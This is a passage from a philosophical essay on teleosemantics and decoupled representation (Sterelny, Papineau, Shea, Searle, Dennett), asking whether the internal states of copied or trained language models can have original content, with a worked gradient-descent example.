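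The paper therefore supports Sterelny's prediction but not the contrast he drew. Its model may also underestimate the value of reliability, because it divides all responses into those that avoid the predator and those that don't. It leaves out the benefit Sterelny emphasized, that one accurate state can serve many purposes.

### Papineau's test for decoupling

Papineau (2004) reviewed the book at length in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*. He agreed that decoupled representations mark a crucial stage in the evolution of thought, and said this was the first book he would recommend to graduate students interested in the subject. Most of his criticisms are that Sterelny draws a sharp division where Papineau sees something more gradual. For example, he thinks Sterelny writes as if abilities like understanding other people's minds must come either from genes or from culture, when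 selection could also have favoured genes that help children learn from their culture.

His main doubt about decoupling concerns response breadth. The vervet may have several states, such as *eagle far away* and *eagle about to strike*, that each lead to one response, rather than a single state, *martial eagle*, that leads to several. In that case the monkey is making finer distinctions than we thought, and its states may be as closely tied to behaviour as the frog's. Sterelny discusses this objection in a footnote, crediting it to Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith, and answers that the state *martial eagle* is still not tied to any one response.

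Papineau calls this "fair enough" but proposes a different test: a state is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. An animal that recognizes a fruit tree will shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Describing what the animal sees in more detail wouldn't explain the difference, because the animal could see exactly the same thing on both occasions.

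Papineau defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce a definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. Without this kind of definition, a sceptic could treat hunger as another cue and say that seeing a tree while hungry triggers climbing, much as a gust of air triggers running. Papineau can reply that hunger's function is to get the animal fed, while the sight of the tree has no such effect of its own. His test therefore requires us to know what some of the animal's states are for, as well as how many things it does.

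Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations appeared late, perhaps when great apes began to track what others were thinking. On Papineau's test they could be much more common, though he warns against assuming that they are. An animal that uses a tree for both shade and fruit, for example, may be responding to the shadow in one case and the fruit in the other. The frog's separate visual channels work roughly this way.

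Learning provides a clearer case. Suppose a rat gets food when it presses a lever after a bell. In stimulus-response learning, the rat associates the bell with pressing, so it presses whenever it hears the bell, even if it isn't hungry. In response-outcome learning, it also registers that pressing produces food, so it presses only when it wants food. Such a rat might respond to the same bell by pressing the lever when it is hungry and pulling a chain when it is thirsty, in which case its representation of the bell would be decoupled.

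Papineau points out that Sterelny had implicitly accepted that rats can do this. The psychologist Tony Dickinson had explained some experiments by saying that rats reason about what to do. Sterelny replied that simple association could explain the results if rats had fairly specific drives and their learned responses depended on which drives were active. Papineau agrees, but this explanation implies that rats have decoupled representations, so they aren't special to apes.

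Response breadth is easier to achieve. Even an animal capable only of stimulus-response learning can learn to respond differently to distant and nearby fruit trees. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, goes further and argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is "ubiquitous among multicellular animals". If so, Sterelny's definition doesn't capture anything much like belief, though Christensen thinks some of the key ideas are right.

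Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this criticism, and against Akins and Pollon, who argue that detection systems can't explain much of even the most basic behaviour. He denies that the account needs major revision, but accepts that Sterelny says little about how simple control gradually becomes complex. He also accepts that behaviour often involves continuous coordination, which makes it hard to separate input from output. For example, when a dragonfly turns towards a mosquito, the turn changes what the dragonfly sees, which can change its next turn.

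If Christensen is right about the definition, Papineau's test offers a way to keep the idea of decoupling. It excludes animals whose responses vary only with what they sense, while preserving what seems most important about beliefs, that they can serve different desires.

### Drives and preferences

Sterelny doesn't think his explanation of beliefs carries over to desires, even though an animal that can respond in several ways needs a way to choose between them. He distinguishes drives, such as thirst, which signal that something in the body has moved away from its proper level, from preferences, which represent a goal in the outside world.

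Sterelny argues that a predator may gain by deceiving a monkey, but no part of the monkey benefits when its stomach sends false signals to its brain. The parts of an animal survive and reproduce together, so selection should make the body's internal signals clear and reliable. This makes the inside of the body a transparent environment, where simple cues work well. An animal that can feel thirsty may not need preferences about drinks. When drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can often decide between them.

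Sterelny does think that preferences have some advantages. They free an animal from immediate rewards, let it rank its goals and help it cope with new needs. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a post on the same blog, discusses his example of social status. Situations that raise a primate's status have no sight, sound or smell in common, so a simple drive couldn't aim at them. The animal has to represent its relationships with others. Sterelny thinks that humans, their closest extinct relatives and perhaps a few other species have preferences, but that drives and other simple processes still control much of what people do. He finds the clearest examples of preferences in games like chess and bridge.

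Papineau examines four of the supposed differences between preferences and drives, and rejects each of them as a dividing line.

Sterelny's first difference is that preferences don't depend on immediate feelings of reward. Papineau cites Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had lost his normal emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without deciding. Papineau concludes that even the desire to reread *Middlemarch* won't lead you to act unless reading it, or imagining reading it, makes you feel good. But feeling good about a future reward isn't the same as getting one immediately, so Sterelny could accept the evidence about Elliott and still maintain this difference.

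The second difference is that preferences, unlike drives, are for changes in the outside world. Papineau's objection to this one seems stronger. The male sex drive is for fertilizing a female or her eggs, even if hormones switch it on and off. So a drive can have an external goal quite different from what regulates it inside the body.

The fact that animals can learn new preferences doesn't make preferences special either. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and will learn other behaviour just to pass it. The effect wears off if food stops following the landmark, but many birds and mammals can acquire new wants in this way.

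The last difference is that preferences can influence behaviour together, whereas the strongest drive takes over. Sterelny mentions chimpanzees that keep quiet while mating so that others won't notice, and sparrows that call others to join them before feeding in a dangerous place. Papineau replies that an animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time has no reason to let one drive exclude the other. If it can't do both, one motive has to exclude the other, whether we call it a drive or a preference. *Drives and Preferences* also suggests that Sterelny may be making this difference true by definition.

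Papineau concludes that people can want more things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation.

Spurrett accepts Sterelny's account of belief but attacks his reason for treating desire separately. Signals inside the body can be unclear even without deception. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, and their proportions vary across the body. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain has to combine many signals to work out how cold the body is. By Sterelny's own reasoning, conditions like these favour robust tracking.

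Even with perfectly clear signals, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Going to a water hole may satisfy an animal's thirst but use up energy and expose it to predators, and being eaten once is far worse than being slightly thirsty every day. A chess player can see the whole board and still not know which move to make. A fixed order of priority may work well enough in many situations, but it is inflexible, and other animals can exploit it as they exploit simple detection systems.

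Spurrett also criticizes Sterelny for associating preferences with representing a goal and working out how to reach it. Spurrett thinks the central feature of desire is its strength, since people generally do what they want most. He proposes that animals evolved a general sensitivity to reward, which lets them compare very different actions. On this view, planning requires an animal to imagine the results of its actions and evaluate them with the same sensitivity.

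This is a plausible account of how animals choose, but it doesn't explain what makes a desire a desire for one thing rather than another. The woman in Papineau's park may find her visits rewarding whether she wants the flowers or the quiet. Papineau can't say when her belief about the spot is true without knowing which she wants, and he can't work that out from the strength of her desire.

### Knowing what causes what

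In Dickinson's experiments, rats pressed a lever for food but stopped if the food came just as often when they didn't press it. If a brief flash came before each of those extra deliveries, they kept pressing, apparently because they treated the flash as another cause of food. So rats can distinguish real causes from some misleading patterns. Sterelny denied that this knowledge was decoupled, because the experiments showed the rats using it only to press levers.

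Papineau agrees and suggests a deeper reason. When a rat hears a bell, its sensory state changes briefly, and that change can combine with hunger or thirst. But the rat's knowledge that pressing the lever brings food may be just a tendency to press it when hungry. If so, the rat can't use this knowledge for anything else, and it could have a decoupled representation of the bell but not of the fact that the lever produces food.

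A person who knew about the lever could also jam it to keep others from eating, or tell a friend how it works. Papineau thinks that most animals store most of their causal knowledge as tendencies to behave in certain ways. They can still chain these tendencies together, as when an animal learns to seek a landmark that leads to food, but they can use each piece of knowledge only in the behaviour that embodies it. He wishes Sterelny had paid more attention to how some animals came to represent causal facts explicitly and draw many kinds of conclusions from them. He leaves open whether this happened only in our recent ancestors.

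### How much of everyday psychology survives

Sterelny asks whether the everyday idea that people act on beliefs and desires describes how their minds work. Fodor thinks it largely does, Churchland thinks it describes them very badly, and Sterelny takes a position between the two. The everyday idea requires at least that people have decoupled representations and represent the goals of their actions, and Sterelny argues that both abilities probably evolved in the human line.

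Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, wondered who had ever doubted this. As far as he knew, no critic of everyday psychology had challenged these basic assumptions, and nobody before Sterelny had clearly distinguished decoupled representations from other kinds. He suggested that, read charitably, Sterelny had noticed a new problem, how such states could have evolved, and offered a solution.

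Stich also asked what Sterelny thinks people get wrong. Sterelny argues that we might predict one another's behaviour successfully without a true theory of the mind, but this argument doesn't show that our theory is false. His chapter on preferences seems to give at least part of an answer. According to Spurrett, Sterelny says there that the preferences we attribute to people don't correspond even roughly to the internal states that control their actions. But this answer depends on his sharp contrast between drives and preferences, which Papineau and Spurrett both give good reasons to doubt.

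Near the end of the book, Sterelny identifies something else that everyday psychology might have got wrong. He once thought evolution could explain fairly directly how mental states represent things. He now doubts that a single natural relation connects all such states with what they are about. He compares this to biologists discovering that "species" means one thing for plants and another for animals. That would be surprising but not disastrous for everyday talk about plants and animals.

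Stich found this too quick. One side thinks that everyday psychology is largely true and the other that it is largely false, and he didn't see how Sterelny could avoid choosing. He guessed that Sterelny thinks people have made a serious but not catastrophic mistake. That position would be coherent, because people could be right that they have beliefs but wrong that "about" always refers to the same relation. Stich himself thinks that much of the effort to explain aboutness in natural terms is confused, because nobody has said clearly what would count as success.

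Sterelny's change of mind brings him closer to Devitt, who expected different concepts to need different explanations. It also means that his account of decoupled representations explains when a state is belief-like but gives no general rule for determining what the state is about.

### Conditions for a belief-like state

Sterelny's account, with Papineau's changes, suggests the following conditions, which we can apply to any system:

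- It has an internal state that tracks some feature of its surroundings.
- Several cues affect this state, so it can go on tracking the feature when one of them is missing or misleading.
- The state can contribute to many different actions and doesn't have the function of producing any particular one.
- The system also has motivational states, whose function is to produce definite results. On Papineau's test, the same belief-like state leads to different actions when it combines with different motivational states.
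- To have preferences in Sterelny's sense, the system must represent its goals, and be able to rank them and learn new ones.
- To have decoupled knowledge of causes, it must be able to use what it has learned from one kind of action in other kinds.

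## Whether a machine's meaning can be its own

Some philosophers think a machine could meet all these conditions and still only mimic something that represents its surroundings. When someone types "2 + 2" into a calculator, it displays "4", which people take to stand for a number. If nobody read it that way, the "4" would apparently be only a pattern on a screen. John Searle thinks the same is true of every computer, however clever its program.

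### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Most people conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers thought that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories, but Searle rejected both claims.

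He imagined doing the computer's work himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with further rules for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to others.
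4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program.
5. With practice, and with better rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about English stories, in the ordinary way. To the people outside, his answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. He argues that following a program can't be enough for understanding, because he has followed every step of this one and a computer running it would have nothing that he lacks.

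According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle was targeting functionalism, especially the view that minds are information-processing systems. His target seems to include Sterelny's first account. But Sterelny also relied on causal links to the world, and Papineau relies on selected functions, so both can accept that a program alone isn't enough, though they disagree with Searle about what is missing.

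### The system and the robot

One reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and work outdoors. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and the system couldn't either, because it would now be just a part of him.

That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. Someone's visual system may compute how sharply brightness changes from point to point even if he has never learned to subtract. Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He argues that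 the only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands anything is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he adds, we could describe a stomach as processing information and say that it understands too.

The systems reply doesn't explain what connects the Chinese symbols with hamburgers, and the burden of explaining this seems to fall on anyone who thinks the system understands the symbols.

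A second reply is that putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to move about, hammer nails and eat, would supply the connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, so it is close to Sterelny's view. Searle thinks people who make this reply concede that symbols aren't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

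But the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the robot's states are about. No nerve cell in a frog knows anything about flies either. On Papineau's theory, the question is whether the robot's states have the function of making its actions suit certain circumstances, and a component can contribute to this function without knowing about it.

Another of Searle's arguments doesn't depend on what the man knows. Searle says that we attribute beliefs to a robot because we can't otherwise explain its behaviour, and that we no longer need them once we find out that a program produces it. But a complete account of the thirsty woman's nerve cells would also explain her movements, and Papineau still needs her belief to explain why she gets water. If a robot regularly found its charging point by many different routes, we would have a similar reason to ask what its states were about.

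Searle also considers a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces it with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, which has one connection for each connection between nerve cells. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, so the simulation copies the pattern of activity without the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

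Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm works only if understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. A simulated chess game with the same moves in the same order is a chess game. Searle could reply that the moves count as chess only because people interpret them that way, but he would then be relying on his general view of computers, not on the rainstorm example.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers the brain a machine. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might also think, and so might an artefact with the brain's causal powers. But he doesn't identify those powers, so we can't tell from his account which artefacts would have them.

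### Harnad's grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's worry as a problem that somebody might solve. He asked what we would have to add to a computer for its symbols to mean something to the computer itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem.

He compared the computer to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work it out, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but a person with no first language would go from one set of meaningless symbols to another.

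Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. The system would need to store sensory input in a form that lets it compare one thing with another. It would also need to detect the features that distinguish horses, for example, from other things, which he thought neural networks could learn to do. The names of such categories would be its basic symbols, and it could combine them to make others. If it could already recognize horses and stripes, we could tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it would recognize the first zebra it saw.

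This closely resembles Devitt and Sterelny's theory, and the disjunction problem arises for it too, since a cow will occasionally set off the horse detector. A learner that gets feedback on its mistakes can correct them, but then the feedback, as well as the link with the senses, helps determine what counts as a mistake.

Engineers now build systems with sensors and feedback. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on a combination of images, language, readings from the robot's body and records of movements. They argue that training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help select actions that produce particular outcomes in the world. Searle's robot had a camera and limbs but no such history of training.

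### Three views of original content

People sometimes say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle explains that we treat our tools this way because they are extensions of our own purposes. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century design for a calculating machine, is a more elaborate example. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the movements of its gears make sense in light of the numbers they represent. But a gear represents a number because people designed and read the machine that way, so its intentionality seems to be derived. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have original intentionality, and even about whether people do.

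Searle regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or milk production. He later argued that a state has content of its own only if it is conscious or could become so. Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, treat consciousness as the source of original intentionality, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. On this view, having an experience as of a red ball is enough for something to appear to you as red and round, whatever caused the experience and whatever your ancestors used such experiences for.

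This view is attractive partly because it promises definite contents. Whenever there is a rabbit in front of you, there is also a collection of connected rabbit parts, so causes and successful actions may not determine which of them you are thinking about. Yet it seems obvious from the inside that you are thinking about the rabbit. But we also seem to represent things unconsciously. Shea describes someone walking down a street who keeps track of the path and of other people, and adjusts each step, without conscious thought. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can reply that these states have content only in a secondary sense, but the states do guide the walker around real people. If the defenders are right, whether a machine has original content depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

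Papineau, Millikan and Sterelny look instead to functions or causal links. None of them requires thinkers to consist of nerve cells. A machine's state could therefore have original content if it had the right history or the right connections with the world. On Sterelny's causal-historical theory, the machine would need either its own groundings or a place in a chain of borrowing. (Its words might be meaningful even without such states. Grindrod (2024) argues that we should judge them by theories of linguistic content and not by theories of thought.)

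Daniel Dennett thinks the distinction between original and derived intentionality is not a deep one. Colin Allen reports in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001) that Dennett first argued that computers have only derived intentionality, and by 1987 had extended the argument to people. In Dennett's view, our bodies are survival machines for our genes, and we can't know what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for in evolutionary terms.

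Dennett describes a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. A metal disc of the right size also puts the machine in this state, but by mistake. If the owner sends the machine to Panama because it will accept a Panamanian coin of the same size, the state then represents that coin, and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks human mental states are no different in principle, except that natural selection designed them.

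However, the comparison doesn't show that human content is borrowed. A sentence borrows its content from people who already have thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts for us to borrow. It may explain how our states came to have content, but a thing can have a property of its own even if something else explains where that property came from.

Dennett also explains content by selection, although he doesn't require beliefs to be real inner states. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* remarks that he seems not to have noticed the conflict, since selection can't favour states that don't exist. Dennett might reply that selection favoured creatures that behave as if they had certain beliefs, whatever happens inside them. This would be consistent, but selection would then act on patterns of behaviour, so an individual belief couldn't get its content from its own function.

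Dennett and Papineau agree that it would be absurd to expect science to discover that people have no beliefs. Dennett takes this to show that beliefs aren't part of a theory that evidence could overturn, while Papineau thinks they are part of such a theory but that the evidence for it is already overwhelming. We don't have the same evidence about a machine. If it behaves as though it had beliefs, that may be enough for Dennett, but Papineau would need to know about its inner states and their history.

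### The accidental replica

The best-known objection to explaining content by history comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This copy, called Swampman, would walk and talk just as Davidson did. He would seem to want to get out of the water and to believe the bank was dry. But selection has never favoured any of his states for anything, so on Papineau's theory he has no beliefs or desires.

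Papineau first replied, in 1993, that physically identical people can think different things. Suppose Bill and Ben are exact duplicates. Bill wants Bill to be warm and Ben wants Ben to be warm, so what is in their heads doesn't fully determine the content of their desires. Papineau suggested that Swampman might be another case in which background makes a difference, but admitted that this was "less than entirely persuasive". Everyone can see that Bill and Ben want different things, but hardly anyone thinks Swampman wants nothing at all, so intuition counts against the theory in Swampman's case.

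He therefore relied mainly on the comparison with glass, which scientists count as a liquid whatever most people would say. He also thought we might one day stop finding his view of the replica strange. Biologists once explained functions without mentioning evolution, and many now use "function" to mean what selection favoured a trait for.

Papineau later changed his mind about this reply. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), he credits the change to Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student who asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems to be worse because they have plans, projects and relationships, which require beliefs and desires.

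Papineau's new reply was that we care about the job beliefs do, not about what does it. A thirsty traveller would happily drink a liquid that looked, tasted and quenched thirst like water but wasn't H₂O, and this wouldn't refute the chemists' claim that water is H₂O. Chemists are describing the liquid that fills our rivers, not every liquid that might have filled them. Papineau said his theory likewise describes what beliefs are in the actual world. In a world full of Swamppeople, something else might do the same job and matter just as much.

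Papineau says that this reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. A few real exceptions might not matter, but if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, his theory would be false. Machines make the reply riskier because many real systems now talk as if they had beliefs. To defend his theory, Papineau would have to argue either that these systems have no states that do what beliefs do, or that any such states have a suitable history.

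Some philosophers doubt that this reply helps even with Swampman. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, contends that calling him fictitious doesn't answer the objection. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, connects the example with the way scientists reason. That connection might matter because a psychologist who studied Davidson and his duplicate would presumably give the same explanation of how each found the bank, without first asking about their ancestors. An imaginary case can bring out this feature of psychological explanation even if nobody ever comes across a Swampman.

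### What a designer contributes

Papineau suspected in 1993 that people who try to imagine an accidental replica may really be imagining one that somebody designed. A designed replica would be no problem for his theory, "for designed states have purposes and so teleological contents." The 2001 paper considers silicon implants that let people with brain damage form beliefs again. It mentions the reply that an implant has a selectional history "of a sort", because it results from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have their own selectional histories.

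This suggests that a designer can give a machine's states content, but it doesn't settle whether that content would be the machine's own. Papineau doesn't pursue that question, and different examples suggest different answers.

A road sign with a picture of a deer gets both its purpose and its content from people. If everyone had agreed to use the same picture for picnic areas, the sign would mean that there was a picnic area ahead. People's desires also partly explain a sheepdog's abilities, because farmers bred sheepdogs to help with sheep. But the content of a dog's perception of a sheep doesn't come from the farmer. The dog will use what it sees to find the sheep even if the farmer has mistaken ideas about what it notices, or no ideas at all.

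So a designer's purposes can determine what a state stands for, as with the sign, or they can explain why the state is there and leave its use to determine what it stands for, as with the dog. We can often tell which by asking whether the designer could be wrong about what the state stands for. The people who decide what a road sign will mean can't easily be wrong about it, but a breeder can certainly be wrong about what a dog's states stand for.

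A programmer who creates a variable called "temperature" is much like the council. If he connects it to a pressure gauge by mistake, it is still supposed to record the temperature, because that is what he meant it to do. The states inside a neural network are more like the dog's. Nobody chose them one by one, and researchers have to investigate what they do. This doesn't prove that they have content, but if they do, it needn't be borrowed from the engineers. Having the right kind of history is a separate condition, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting it.

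An implant may begin like the variable and become more like the dog. Once it is in the patient's brain, she uses it to catch buses and find food, and learning can preserve the connections that help her. Papineau also imagines a "Swampimplant" that forms by chance overnight and is used by a surgeon by mistake. A sensible patient would not complain if it worked. Papineau allows that learning can provide functions, so even an accidental implant could presumably acquire some after the operation.

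### Selection as the essence of representation

Papineau later offered a positive argument that history is part of the nature of representation, in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022). He was responding to Peter Schulte, who had denied that selection explains content as H₂O explains water. Schulte observed that two descriptions can pick out the same thing without either giving its nature. Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Being H₂O explains why it boils and flows as it does. A state's distant history doesn't seem to explain what the state does now, because Swampman's states do the same things without that history.

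Papineau replies that the nature of a kind must instead explain why certain features regularly go together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, an ability to swoop and a large beak or mouth. They share this combination because selection favoured similar ways of catching insects in flight, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

He thinks that representation in animals is a kind of this sort. Sophisticated eyes, for example, have evolved separately dozens of times. Systems that represent things generally share five features:

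- One part produces inner states, and another part uses them to choose behaviour that suits the circumstances.
- There is a range of states for a range of circumstances, such as flies in different directions.
- The system can recognize the same thing in different conditions, as a monkey recognizes a leopard from various angles.
- It uses intermediate states, such as representations of edges, to produce more complex ones.
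- Learning adjusts both what produces the states and how the animal responds to them.

These features regularly occur together because selection made animals better at fitting their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau concludes that this history is the essence of representation, and that Swampman definitely wouldn't represent anything. In 2001 he had allowed that one could say Swamppeople would have beliefs in a world with enough of them.

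He still concedes to his opponents that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that explaining representation by functions that don't depend on history can be productive. So if we only want to know when a robot's actions will succeed, we may not need to settle whether its states have the right history.

Beni's *David Papineau on AI and Agency* includes this paper in the reading list for an interview with Papineau, but the paper doesn't discuss computers. It states its conclusion in two ways, which have different implications for them. In one place, a system represents only if natural selection has shaped it to help animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances, which seems to exclude every machine. In another, the essential property is having been selected to fit behaviour to conditions, with no mention of animals. The argument seems to support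 the broader version. If engineers built machines with all five features, natural selection acting on animals wouldn't directly explain why those features occurred together, so the explanation would have to include design or training. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more radical possibility that the best theory of content for artificial networks will differ substantially from the one for animals.

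### A much shorter history

Shea also bases content on functions, but he allows the history behind them to be very short. He defines a *task function* as a result that a system produces reliably in varied conditions and that has been stabilized by natural selection, by learning with feedback, or by contributing to the organism's own survival. If an animal survives a cold night partly because it shivered, shivering can have a function even if the animal never has any young.

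On Shea's account, Swampman would have no functions when he first appeared, but he could soon acquire some. If he found a stream and drank from it, drinking would help keep him alive, and he could learn where to go next time. Papineau also accepts selection through learning, so Shea's main addition is survival. Shea's account fits better with the intuition that Swampman has beliefs, since he would lack them only for a short time.

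But that short time is still awkward, because Swampman finds the stream on his first attempt in exactly the way he finds it on his tenth. If a true belief explains his later successes, it is odd that the first needs a different explanation. Shea could answer that a pattern requires more than one success, and that content helps to explain patterns. This is reasonable, though it means that Swampman's first success was, in a sense, luck.

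### Copies and coincidences

Engineers often copy trained models. Suppose they copy one exactly, and a faulty machine fills its memory at random and happens to produce the same weights. Given the same text, the copy and the randomly produced model would calculate the same probabilities for the next word. The philosophers' views weren't designed for these cases, but they have fairly clear implications for them.

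| View | The exact copy | The same weights by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Running the program gives it no content, as with the original | The same |
| Phenomenal intentionality | It has original content only if it is conscious | The same |
| Sterelny's causal-historical theory | It keeps any links the original had | It has no links with the past |
| Papineau | It keeps any functions the original had | It has no functions |
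| Shea | It keeps any functions the original had | It has no functions until it acquires a history |
| Dennett | We can interpret it just as we interpret the original | The same |

Even a new copy can have functions on Papineau's account, which requires only that past selection explain why a thing is here now. If training is a kind of selection, the copy meets this condition, because the engineers copied weights that training had produced. Each new heart meets it too, because past selection explains why animals have hearts. If copying removed a state's functions, the models that people use would have none, because they are copies.

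Sterelny's theory gives a similar result. If the original had borrowed the name "Aristotle" from people who wrote about him, the copy would extend the same chain. The chance model would have no such link, even if it produced the same sentences. Papineau also reports doubt about whether an accidental replica of himself could think about his wife, whom the replica had never met.

The chance model will almost certainly never exist. A model with a billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, needs 16 billion digits in all, and the chance of getting every one right at random is one in a number about 4.8 billion digits long. Training normally starts from random weights, but networks in that state produce nonsense. They aren't a problem for Papineau's theory, because they don't appear to have beliefs.

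On Shea's account, the chance model is less well placed than Swampman to acquire functions. Swampman can learn and has a body to keep alive, so he will soon acquire them. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and it isn't an organism. Its owners might keep it running because they liked its answers, but it isn't clear that Shea's third process covers survival through other people's choices. If they trained it further and feedback changed its weights, learning could begin to give some of its states functions, though not necessarily the ones that the original's states had.

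## Whether training gives internal states a function

On Papineau's theory, training can give a language model's internal states functions only if it is a kind of selection, meaning that it keeps some features of the model because of what they do. It isn't enough that training explains why the model has the weights it has, since rain explains the shape of a valley without giving the valley a function.

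### One step of training

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent. A network with a single weight, *w*, and a single input, *x*, is enough to show the method. It computes the probability, *p*, that the answer to some question is "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × x))

Suppose that the weight starts at 0, the input is 1 and the correct answer is "yes", which we write as 1. The computer then takes these steps:

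1. It computes the probability. Since e^0 is 1, *p* is 1/2, or 0.5.
2. It measures the error, called the loss, as −ln *p*. This is about 0.69, and it would be 0 if the network had been certain of the right answer.
3. It works out how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For this network the slope is (p − 1) × x, which is −0.5. The minus sign means that a higher weight would give a lower loss.
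4. It multiplies the slope by the learning rate, a number the engineers choose, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 1, the new weight is 0.5.

Given the same input, the network now computes a probability of about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. A second step would raise the weight to about 0.88 and the probability to 0.71.

A network with two inputs shows how training separates useful inputs from useless ones. In the four examples below, input A always matches the correct answer and input B is unrelated to it. Both weights start at 0, so the network gives every example a probability of 0.5. Each example changes each weight by the correct answer (1 or 0) minus 0.5, multiplied by that weight's input.

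| Input A | Input B | Correct answer | Push on A's weight | Push on B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | No | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| | | Average | +0.5 | 0 |

After one step, A's weight is 0.5 and B's is still 0. The network now responds to A because responding to A reduces the error. We explain hearts in the same way when we say that animals have them because they pump blood.

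### Adjusting one network or choosing among many

*Learning and Selection* requires that selection involve varied items that produce copies at different rates. By that standard, training our network may not be selection. The network had only one weight at a time, and there was no rival network with a weight of −0.5 to die out. The process seems closer to tuning a guitar string than to selective breeding, because it adjusts a single item.

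Yet we could get much the same result by breeding. Suppose we make two copies of the one-weight network, with weights of 0.1 and −0.1, and test both. Their losses are about 0.64 and 0.74. We then delete the worse one, make two slightly different copies of the better one, and repeat. This meets all the conditions, and it also pushes the weight upwards. Gradient descent finds the same direction by calculating how networks with nearby weights would perform, without building them. It would be strange if testing the alternatives gave the weight a function but calculating their results did not.

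A strict selectionist could answer that this is the difference between selection and design. An engineer can calculate how thick a cable must be without testing thinner ones. But the cable still has a function, and Papineau accepts functions that come from design. With design, the worry was that the content might belong to the designer, as it does with a road sign. That worry is weaker for training, because the calculation uses only the slope of the loss, and nobody has to decide what any internal state will stand for.

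Papineau's own account of learning also requires less than *Learning and Selection*. He says that learning strengthens the pathways that lead to certain results and weakens the others. This describes gradient descent quite well. Shea's task functions also allow for learning with feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as selection through learning, and add that because engineers choose between designs, these models are at least as much a product of selection as other artefacts.

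Training can probably give some states functions, but not every state in the trained network. Networks start with random weights, and each training step changes billions of them together, so a state may be left over from the start or be a side effect of some other change. To show that a state has a function, we would need evidence that its effects helped lower the loss.

### What a word's numbers are about

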